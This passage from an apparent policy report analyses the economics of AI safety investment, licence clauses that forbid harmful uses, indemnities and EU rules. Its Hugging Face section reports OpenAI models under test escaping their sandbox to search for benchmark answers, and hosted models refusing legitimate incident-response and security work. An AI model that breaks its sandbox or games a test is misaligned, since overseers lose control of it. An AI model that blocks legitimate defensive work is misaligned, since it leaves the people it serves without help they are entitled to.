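Because only the firms bear the cost of accidents, the provider profits from its safety work only through higher access fees. With a subscription fee and equal bargaining power, it collects half of what its safety work saves each firm while paying for all of the work. It invests less in safety if it charges by the token, because per-token fees raise the firms' costs and they use the model less.

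As before, a firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, with N now standing for the effective amount of safety data. This amount has two parts:

N = k + n^ρ

Here k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general data helps a travel agency less than examples from its own customers. If an extra unit of data costs the firm λ, and A measures how much its profit falls when its unit costs rise, the firm wants a total of

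N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The firm adds safety data to the provider's until the total reaches the amount it wants, or adds nothing if the provider has already supplied that much. Suppose the firm wants a total of 100. If the provider contributes 60, the firm adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the firm adds only 20, so its chatbot is no safer. The provider's extra data saves the firm money, but it makes the chatbot safer only once the provider's contribution passes 100.

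Competition gives each firm an extra reason to invest in safety data, because a firm with lower accident costs can win sales from its rivals. Most of those sales merely move from one firm to another, so each firm wants more safety data than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

The formulas give the following results if β is 1 and the firms' products are moderately interchangeable (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation). The amount each of two competing firms would want is set at 100.

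| Competing firms | Safety data each firm wants | Amount that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

As the number of firms grows, competing firms' safety investment rises further above what a cartel would choose, but the total doesn't always rise. Each firm sells less, so it has less to gain from cheaper production and wants less safety data. With enough firms, the provider can charge so many customers for the same safety work that it may supply more than the firms want to add themselves, and the total rises again.

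Several assumptions limit how well this analysis applies to real developers. The firms are identical, and none can drive the others out of business. A firm with too little safety data loses only a modest amount, so the analysis can't cover an error that bankrupts a company, let alone a catastrophe.

Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful. The term a already includes the best balance between caution and helpfulness, and more data only brings the model closer to that balance. This assumption is reasonable when a travel agency trains a chatbot for its own purposes, since wrongly refusing a customer is one of the errors the agency wants to remove. It is a poor assumption when a provider sets one level of caution for everyone, because the provider's preferred balance may be far from the developer's.

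Open-weight competitors appear only in an extension, where they give firms an alternative to the hosted model. This lowers the fee the provider can charge but doesn't change how much the provider invests in safety. Firms that switch generally end up with less safety data in total because they no longer get the provider's. The extension assumes the two models are otherwise alike, so it can't represent a developer who picks an open-weight model because that model refuses fewer requests.

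### Harm to people outside the sale

The more serious objection to relying on developers' preferences is that b includes only the harm the firm itself suffers. Harm to anyone else, such as the victims of scam emails written with a travel agency's chatbot, is an externality, and markets usually provide too little protection against it.

Suppose a firm pays for only a quarter of the harm its chatbot causes, and β is again 1. By Tsoy's formula, leaving competition aside, the firm would collect half as much safety data as it would if it paid for all the harm, and its chatbot would cause twice as many accidents per unit of output. Competition makes up some of the difference. With five firms, as in the table, each would collect about 24% less than the amount that would maximise joint profit if the industry paid for all the harm. If the firms paid for none of it, competition would not lead them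 to collect more safety data.

Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do directly to consumers. In an extension that includes this harm, the best level of safety spending can fall. Safer chatbots are cheaper to operate, so firms use them more, and if many accidents would happen even with perfect training, greater use leads to more accidents. Where training can prevent most of the harm, the best level rises.

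Misuse widens the gap further. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) points out that any doctor could tell you how to poison someone without a trace. Murderous doctors are rare because the long training that gives them this skill also teaches them professional ethics. An AI model can give the same advice to someone without that training. The people in danger aren't customers of the firm that supplied the advice, and they have no say in which model the firm chose.

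Providers sometimes go beyond what their customers ask for. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies may have acted from conscience, or from fear of regulation or a public disaster, but these motives depend little on whether developers prefer the safer model.

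Refusals can hurt outsiders too. If a model won't help a company investigate a break-in, the people whose data the company holds may stay exposed longer. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model protects the public.

### The Hugging Face breach

This happened to some extent at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left out the filters it runs on its public products. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that let them install packages, used it to reach the internet, and searched Hugging Face's systems for the benchmark's answers.

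An intruder got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

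Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions to work out what had happened. When its staff sent the real attack commands and malicious code to hosted models, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face therefore switched because of the refusals, by its own account. The company also valued keeping the stolen credentials and attack data in-house, but described this as a second benefit. It had tried the hosted models first, so privacy can't have been decisive. A later technical timeline named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work", according to a passage quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), so they evidently did some of it.

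OpenAI's account confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for the investigation when the two companies made contact, but it doesn't mention the refusals. The evidence for those comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. However, Hugging Face had little reason to waste time during an intrusion on tools it didn't expect to use.

Other accounts added details that Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't support:

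- Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that GLM-5.2 also helped detect the attack. Hugging Face credits detection to its existing monitoring system, which uses a language model that it doesn't name.
- Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, wrote that changing models delayed the response. Hugging Face reported no such delay and stressed how fast the analysis was.
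- Washington Examiner's *The ‘dangerous’ AI models are the ones saving us* included OpenAI's models among those that blocked the work. The passage Forlini quotes concerns only Anthropic's.

Bianco also calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", but in CAISI's tests it refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. A model can therefore have some safeguards and still be useful to an investigator.

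### Whether guardrails drive legitimate users away

Critics of guardrails quickly cited the case. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said that restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble only makes America less competitive. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accepted that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but compared models to hammers, whose safety depends mostly on the user. But Hugging Face itself said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

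Bianco calls the burden of such refusals a "safety penalty", which falls on defenders but not attackers. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because it has the hardware and expertise. Most companies would have to go back to reading the logs by hand. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep a fallback available.

TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing some security companies to combine several models and to run open-weight ones themselves. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, argues that providers' policies are driving law-abiding specialists to Chinese models such as GLM, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026).

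Nobody appears to have counted how many users have left, and refusals aren't their only reason for leaving. InternetUA also quotes Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, whose colleagues use their own machines to search for unknown software flaws so that the material never leaves the company. Such a flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Stagno's colleagues wouldn't use a hosted model for this work even if it never refused.

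In July 2026, guardrails on leading American models were still withholding help with cyberattacks that an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. Bianco says open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but in that month's official tests of cyberattacks, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored less than half the average of the leading American models. The critics are therefore also too quick to conclude that guardrails achieve nothing because attackers can use open-weight models, though this argument for guardrails weakens as those models catch up.

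Loosening guardrails also carries risks for providers. According to Forlini, in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber guardrails. A month later, Anthropic lost the work at Hugging Face because of refusals. A provider can lose its whole market for a model by being too permissive, but loses only some security customers by being too cautious, so a sensible company will err on the side of refusing.

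The same request can come from an attacker or a defender, and it may not be clear from the wording which. With verified access, a provider checks who its users are and can relax the guardrails for defenders alone. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's scheme covers searching for flaws, analysing malware and testing fixes, with further levels of approval for riskier work such as building exploits. Both companies still forbid clearly harmful uses.

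Verification also burdens developers. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer angrily describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to supply identity documents, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days with no guarantee of approval. A large security firm can manage this, but a developer with one small bug probably won't bother.

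Approved users don't always get what they were promised. Specialists told InternetUA that the same request might get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another. This matters because, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. It is also hard to build a procedure around an unreliable tool, even if it works most of the time.

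Verified access can also come too late. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme only after the attack. Hugging Face's analysis took hours, while an application to Anthropic's programme can take days, so verified access helps in an emergency only if the company applied beforehand.

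## Licences that forbid harmful uses

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can't stop people from misusing the model by closing their accounts. Some providers have tried to make up for this with behavioural-use clauses, which are licence terms that forbid named uses of a model, such as fraud or harassment. These clauses spread quickly in 2022 and 2023 but have since lost ground to licences with almost no conditions. Developers who build on a restricted model also seldom pass its restrictions on.

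### How a responsible AI licence works

A responsible AI licence (RAIL) lets people use, modify and share a model, and lists the uses it forbids. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same list on the recipient. "Copyleft" software licences such as the GPL similarly require anyone who distributes a modified program to do so on the original terms.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea of licences that forbid harmful uses to 2018. The best-known variant, OpenRAIL, allows any use that is not on its forbidden list, including commercial use. Other variants allow only research.

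McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues' *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes a free tool the team later released for writing these licences. Every licence it produces contains 10 standard clauses. They forbid, among other things, warfare, exploiting people because of a protected characteristic, spreading false information for profit, imitating someone's voice without consent, and giving medical advice without accreditation. The tool's users can add up to 15 more clauses.

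Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the company's open-weight Gemma models from before April 2026, work in much the same way. Suppose a travel agency trains one of these models further and puts it on its website as a chatbot:

1. The agency accepts the terms simply by using the model.
2. It may not break the law with the model or use it for anything on Google's separate list of prohibited uses.
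3. Offering the chatbot online counts as distribution. The agency must therefore include the restrictions in its own terms of use as an "enforceable provision" and tell its customers about them.
4. If the agency breaks any term, Google may end the agreement, and the agency must then delete every copy, including its own modified version.

The terms also apply to a different model that the agency trains on Gemma's output to make it behave like Gemma.

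A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, sets almost no conditions. Anyone who redistributes the model has to keep the licence text and copyright notice with it, but the licence does not forbid any use of the model, even fraud.

### The open-source objection

Free-software advocates believe that everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it, and share modified versions. Behavioural-use clauses take away the first of these freedoms. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves open-source licences, began work on a definition of open-source AI partly in response to these clauses.

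A licence clause broad enough to cover a harm usually covers some harmless uses too. One of the tool's 10 standard clauses forbids using a model for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, and gives predicting crime as an example. Read literally, it would stop a charity from using the model to help asylum seekers fill in forms.

A developer who combines several restricted components will probably have to follow the strictest terms among them. McDuff and colleagues add that a project containing GPL code may not be able to use an OpenRAIL licence at all.

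One argument for using licences rather than relying on legislation alone is that legislation is slow and has to be general, while a provider knows the weaknesses of its own model. For example, a translation model that makes many mistakes may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical documents. A model card could warn against the medical use, but a developer who ignores a model card doesn't break an agreement, whereas one who ignores a licence does. Whether that difference matters in practice depends on enforcement.

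### How many models have these clauses

The share of models under RAILs rose quickly until January 2024 and then fell, although the number of models kept growing.

| Date | Models under these licences | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 78,000 | 12.1% |
| April 2025, broader definition | 114,797 | 19.0% |

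The first three rows come from McDuff and colleagues' 2024 study of 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face. For their 2025 study they examined 1.7 million models and reported that 12.1% had RAILs and 61.5% had open-source licences. These must be percentages of licensed models, as in 2024, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than a million and only about 650,000 models had any licence. The two studies are therefore comparable. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share.

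The size of the fall depends on which licences count. The 24.0% for January 2024 leaves out 3,566 models under Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also forbids certain uses. Including them would raise the share to 26.0%. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of the last row, counted all licences written specifically for machine learning. The share fell on either definition. The totals imply that only about 8% to 16% of the models that gained a licence after January 2024 had one of these licences.

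Even at their peak, the use of RAILs overstated how many providers had deliberately chosen them. The image generator Stable Diffusion had an OpenRAIL licence, and anyone who modified it was supposed to keep those terms, so one company's decision could be repeated across thousands of models. Text-to-image models were the most common kind under RAILs. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

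In interviews for the 2024 study, four researchers and developers who had released projects under such licences all said they wanted to share their work without endorsing every use of it. One said that writing a licence was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it didn't have. The free tool was meant to help with that, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. About a quarter of those licences included a clause against intentional deception, while only 13% to 14% included one about death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing physical harm.

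### Where the leading providers have gone

| Family | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: behavioural-use clauses | R1: MIT |
| Google's Gemma | Before Gemma 4: list of prohibited uses | Gemma 4: Apache 2.0 |
| Meta's Llama and Muse | Llama 2: list of prohibited uses, plus extra licensing requirements above 700 million monthly users | Muse Spark Open: Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms" |
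| Moonshot's Kimi | K2: MIT, but large businesses must display the model's name | K3: Moonshot's own licence, with a separate agreement for large hosting businesses |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Open-source licences without behavioural-use clauses | Qwen 3.6-Plus: no public weights |

Google explained its change in *Gemma 4* (2026), arguing that developers need autonomy, control and clarity, and that Apache 2.0 would let them build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". This fits the survey in which 31% of respondents were prioritising licensing terms. However, the old terms, which many users had probably never read, can't have put off very many developers, because people had already downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants.

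Restrictions on one component can also limit what others can release. The Allen Institute for AI first published Dolma, a collection of training text, under a licence with behavioural-use clauses. It later switched to a more open licence, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that text under Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion also moved from a RAIL to an open-source licence, but then went back to a RAIL.

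Other providers have added conditions that protect their business. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the changes to Moonshot's licences. Kimi K2 used the MIT licence with only one change, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Maffulli (2025) raised this clause on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, where "badgeware" means software that must carry its maker's name. Kimi K3's licence goes further by requiring any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, counting its affiliates, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. MiniMax M2.7, another Chinese model, requires written permission for any commercial use, according to the developer site BestHub.

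These commercial conditions would not stop a small fraudster, who would earn too little to trigger Moonshot's clauses and would not ask MiniMax for permission.

Meta released its latest large open-weight model in October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the licence in one sentence, about who may use the model for free. It gives more space to safety, including extra safety training because the weights are public. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has not released the weights of a more advanced model, Muse Wonder.

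### What happens to the clauses downstream

Clauses that forbid harmful uses reach the finished product only if developers pass them on at every step from the original model. If 80% of developers did so at each step, only about half of the models three steps away would still have the clauses. The share of developers who pass them on appears to be much lower than 80%, at least where models become part of applications.

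Jewitt and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned any of the 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 "likes". They checked that the code loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, then compared the model's licence with the application's. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) involved a breach of the model's licence by the researchers' rules. In 85% of those cases, an application with a permissive licence used a model with a machine-learning licence. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to an application with the same kind of licence.

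The 35.5% probably overstates how often developers broke the law. Much of this code contains the model's name and an instruction to download it from Hugging Face. A programmer who publishes such code hasn't distributed the model, and may not have to pass on its terms. Even a developer who does distribute the model can put a permissive licence on their own code, as long as they also include the model's terms. The result also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. Jewitt and colleagues tried two older sets of rules, which take little or no account of behavioural-use clauses, and found violations in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links.

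Still, someone who finds one of these applications on GitHub will usually see a permissive licence and no sign that the model's own licence forbids any uses.

Derivative models are a clearer case, because a developer who modifies a model and uploads the result is certainly distributing it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used public data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to link fine-tuned models to the ones they came from. The licence label changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links. They then ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many of these changes as possible ran from an earlier licence to a later one. The best ordering fit 84% of the changes, and the licences at its start were mostly restrictive, including those of Gemma and Llama. When the label changed from the Gemma licence, the new label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT,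 although Google's terms required developers to pass on its restrictions.

The general OpenRAIL label comes after Apache 2.0 in the ordering, so some developers probably moved the other way, adding restrictions to models that had none.

Laufer and colleagues interpret the drift as a sign that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain much of the drift. They found that derivative models' cards were about half as long as their parents', and that roughly 30% contained wording typical of automatic generation. A developer who spends two minutes on a card may pick the most familiar licence from the menu without considering its terms.

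Most developers don't obey even the much lighter terms of permissive licences, which suggests that they don't object specifically to restrictions on use. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where all three had permissive labels, it scanned the files for the licence text and a copyright notice.

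| | Licence text and copyright notice both present |
|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models. Only 5.75% of the applications that used a model with complete paperwork kept the notice. Jewitt and colleagues warn that a label without the text may not give developers the legal permission they think they have. A court might well accept the label as evidence of what the provider intended, but a cautious company would not want to rely on that.

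The gap between the two platforms suggests that habits and tools matter more than opinions about licences. GitHub projects normally contain a licence file, while a provider on Hugging Face can enter "MIT" in a model's metadata without adding one. Better tools could correct many of these mistakes. Software built by Jewitt and colleagues for their 2025 study found at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

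### Who could sue

The provider is the most likely claimant, and it could sue for breach of contract or for copyright infringement. Both would be difficult.

In a contract case, the provider has to show that the user agreed to the terms. Google's terms treat any use as acceptance, but that would be hard to argue against someone who downloaded a derivative labelled Apache 2.0 and never saw the terms. Even a provider that won might recover little, because damages compensate the claimant's own loss, and a provider that gave a model away for free loses little money when a stranger commits fraud with it. A court order to stop the misuse would be more useful, if the provider could find the person.

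Copyright is attractive to providers because it doesn't depend on an agreement. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement, and someone who breaks the conditions of a licence may no longer have permission. In 2008, a US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*.

However, copyright may not protect weights at all, because an automated process produces them and American copyright law requires a human author. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who study technology law and AI, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights are largely outside copyright and that the restrictions on them may therefore be unenforceable.

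Even if copyright protects a model's weights, breaking a ban on particular uses might not infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that players who broke a video game's ban on automated play had breached a contract but had not infringed copyright. The court reasoned that the ban had nothing to do with copying or the copyright owner's other exclusive rights. A clause against harassment looks similar. Under Google's terms, disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, where federal judges have to follow that decision.

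The people a behavioural-use clause is supposed to protect are in an even weaker position. Someone cheated by a fraudster's chatbot isn't a party to the model's licence and generally can't sue under it. They can sue the fraudster under ordinary law, but they could do that without the clause.

No court had tested these clauses when McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025. Lemley and Henderson found that providers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order.

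It can be hard to tell whether a company has complied with even a commercial condition that looks easy to check. Anysphere's coding tool Cursor built a model on Kimi K2.5, whose licence had the same rule about displaying the name. Digital Applied (2026) calls Cursor's compliance an unresolved question, since the tool had reportedly passed $1 billion in annual revenue, or about $83 million a month. Moonshot may have waived the requirement privately, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Cursor had to display the name. They would have far more trouble finding out whether an anonymous user was writing scam emails.

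### What the clauses can do without a lawsuit

A clause can still deter people who have something to lose. A company's lawyers will read the licence, and its customers may ask whether it complies. A clause matters most for uses that are legal but that the provider objects to, such as military work or a chatbot that doesn't tell users it is a machine. It adds very little against fraud or malware, because anyone willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about a licence. In the worked example at the start, clauses might prevent some incidents among the 10,000 ordinary deployments but would have almost no effect on the 20 deliberate misusers.

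Clauses also show what a provider considers acceptable, and some buyers value that. PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, prefers models that are highly open but whose licence "does not allow unethical usage". A provider could therefore attract government customers by including such clauses. They are weak evidence of how safe the model is, though, because any provider can easily copy a standard list.

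A safeguard that requires a provider to give something up is better evidence of its commitment to safety than a licence term. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing its weights. Moonshot says this made the model worse at hacking. The change also applies to people who never read the licence.

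A clause may be most useful as grounds for removing a model from a platform. Hugging Face doesn't have to wait for a court before taking down a derivative that breaks the original licence. Companies that run open-weight models for others can also cut off a customer, and they handle much of the traffic. Seven of them offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter when its weights came out. Google's old terms reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which can be enforced when the model runs on such a company's servers but hardly at all when it runs on a private machine. Removing a model from a platform also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

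A licence can be enforced only after somebody notices a violation. Code-scanning software can identify which model a project uses, but often not what the project uses it for. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public channel for complaints, along with digital fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks that identify its output. Until such tools are reliable, platforms will mostly catch derivatives whose developers advertise a forbidden use in the name or model card.

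Dropped licence terms are much easier to detect than forbidden uses. Hugging Face already records many models' parents and licences, which is how Laufer and colleagues found their 48,000 changes. When a developer uploads a derivative, the platform could compare its licence with the parent's, warn about mismatches such as a Gemma derivative labelled Apache 2.0, and attach the original terms by default. The next developer would then at least see the restrictions, even if they chose to ignore them.

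## Contracts and laws that reward safe deployment

Some contracts and laws reward developers for keeping safeguards on, for example by promising to pay their legal bills or giving them a defence if the state sues. A licence clause only penalises developers who are caught breaking it. To claim a reward, a developer has to prove that it met the conditions, so missing records count against it. Missing records help a developer that has broken a ban, because the government has to find and prove the violation.

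Indemnities and legal defences reward developers only if they would otherwise face liability. A promise to cover copyright claims is worth nothing to a developer nobody would sue, and a legal defence is worth only as much as the penalty it removes.

### Microsoft's promise to pay copyright claims

Microsoft (2024) promises to defend any commercial customer sued for copyright infringement over its use of Microsoft's Copilot assistants or Azure OpenAI Service, or over their output. It will also pay any resulting judgment or settlement. This Customer Copyright Commitment applies only if the customer used the guardrails and filters built into the product.

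Some Copilots have fixed safety systems, so their users have nothing to configure. A developer building on Azure can change the system prompt and the filters, and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what has to stay in place. Suppose a travel agency uses Azure to write destination guides:

1. Its system prompt must tell the model to avoid infringing copyright. Microsoft supplies sample wording.
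2. The agency must test the application for output that reproduces other people's work, deal with any significant and continuing copying, and keep a report.
3. It must keep on a filter that blocks protected text.
4. It must also keep on a filter that blocks jailbreaks.
5. If someone sues, the agency must give Microsoft the report and show that it met all the requirements, including others in Microsoft's general product terms.

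If the agency drops one of these measures, it loses the promise for that application. Developers of code generators may let the filter label matching code instead of blocking it, as long as they follow the cited licence. Image generators need only the first two measures. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing product, customers normally have six months to comply.

Azure developers can use an asynchronous filter, which flags text after the application has received it. Since May 2024, one condition of Microsoft's coverage has excluded text that this filter flags late. With this filter, the agency can have a faster chatbot, but it bears the risk for the passages most likely to lead to a claim.

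The promise increases what a developer loses by switching a filter off. Under the earlier rule, a developer keeps a safeguard as long as n × c, the total burden of its interruptions, is less than k + L, the effort of removing it plus the expected loss without it. With the promise, the rule becomes

n × c < k + L + q × D × s,

where q is the yearly chance of a lawsuit despite the filters, D is the cost of a lawsuit, and s is the chance that Microsoft pays. If q is 1 in 500, D is $1 million and s is 0.9 (all invented figures), the promise is worth $1,800 a year. The agency would then keep a filter that costs it $1,500 a year in lost business for the sake of the promise alone. If it put s at only 0.5, the promise would be worth $1,000 and might not be enough.

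Customers have some reason to doubt that Microsoft will pay. They must not give a Copilot any input they have no right to use, and Directions on Microsoft (2023) quotes an analyst, Cherry, who warned that this condition might work as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for the company. For example, an employee who pastes in a competitor's brochure may not know who owns the text.

The promise also covers only copyright infringement. The jailbreak filter is the required measure most likely to protect the public from anything else. The list doesn't require a filter for violence, self-harm or fraud, although Azure customers must separately follow a code of conduct. Copyright suits these promises because a publisher can recognise its own work and sue, whereas someone cheated by a scam email rarely knows which model wrote it.

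Within those limits, the promise counters a problem in Tsoy's analysis, where providers tend to spend too little on safety. Microsoft pays for infringement by customers who kept their filters on, so it gains directly from making the filters work. But the customers have less reason to do more than the list requires.

Microsoft could measure whether the promise changed developers' behaviour. Developers of text applications have needed the jailbreak filter since December 2023, while developers of image generators have not. If use of the filter rose more among text developers after that date, the promise would be a likely cause. Microsoft does not appear to have published such figures.

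### Other providers and insurers

OpenAI and Google have made similar promises to business customers, and their terms have excluded customers who disable the supplied filters. Such promises suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a provider that gives away weights earns nothing from each copy to pay for lawsuits and can't easily check whether a filter was running. A company that hosts open-weight models for others could make the promise instead, since it has paying customers and can see their settings.

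Insurance could also cover models that run on a developer's own machines. An insurer can ask for logs, inspect the filters or refuse a claim because the developer switched them off, even if it doesn't host the model. It could cover wrong advice and data leaks as well as copyright claims, and charge less to developers with better safeguards.

But to set that discount, the insurer has to know how much a safeguard reduces claims, and there is little reliable data on AI incidents. An insurer without such data may exclude AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has instead linked insurance to audits against its own standard. Neither development yet shows that cheaper cover persuades developers to keep safeguards.

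Like the copyright promises, a liability policy gives the developer no reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace.

### Europe's lighter duties for open-source models

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give developers the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. For models released under a free and open-source licence, providers don't have to supply the documentation for regulators or developers, or appoint a representative.

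The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to have. Open-weight providers of such models have to assess and reduce serious risks, just as closed-weight providers do.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explained which licences qualify:

| Licence term | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
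| Research or non-commercial use only | Lost |
| No redistribution | Lost |
| Extra licence needed above a certain number of users | Lost |
| Separate commercial licence for particular uses | Lost |
| Credit to the original provider | Kept |
| Same or similar terms for modified versions | Kept |
| Proportionate ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Kept |

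By this list, Llama 2's licence would fail because of its rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Kimi K3's would probably fail because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access, or if it offers a model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. It may still sell optional support.

Behavioural-use clauses can be acceptable, but a long standard list of them might not be. The Commission says in its guidelines that safety terms must be specific, proportionate and based on objective criteria. A clause broad enough to stop a charity from helping asylum seekers with forms could fail to meet these requirements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

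The exemption rewards openness more than safety. A provider can train a model never to refuse a request, publish it under the MIT licence and still qualify. The provider also does not have to write documentation for developers, although it must publish the model's capabilities, limitations and instructions for use.

There is also no good evidence that the exemption has changed licences. Google switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 after the guidelines appeared, but gave other reasons. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for R1 in January 2025, six months before the guidelines.

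Developers gain little from the exemption because most of them never had these duties. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider under the Act only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and training a model to stop refusing requests requires far less.

The Act also gives European developers a reason to prefer models whose providers accept its rules. If a provider outside the EU clearly bars the use of its model in the EU, and a European travel agency builds a chatbot on it anyway, the Commission would treat the agency as the model's provider, with all the duties that follow.

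### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission then focuses on checking whether they follow the Code, and may reduce a fine because of measures they took under the Code. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain how else it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

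The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI rewards providers that sign it for being easy to inspect. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the law, because only formal European standards can do that. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that part. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other large American providers signed, but some may have intended to take the same measures anyway.

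The reward became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

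Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027. The rules for high-risk applications would affect many developers more directly. They start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### American states that offer a defence

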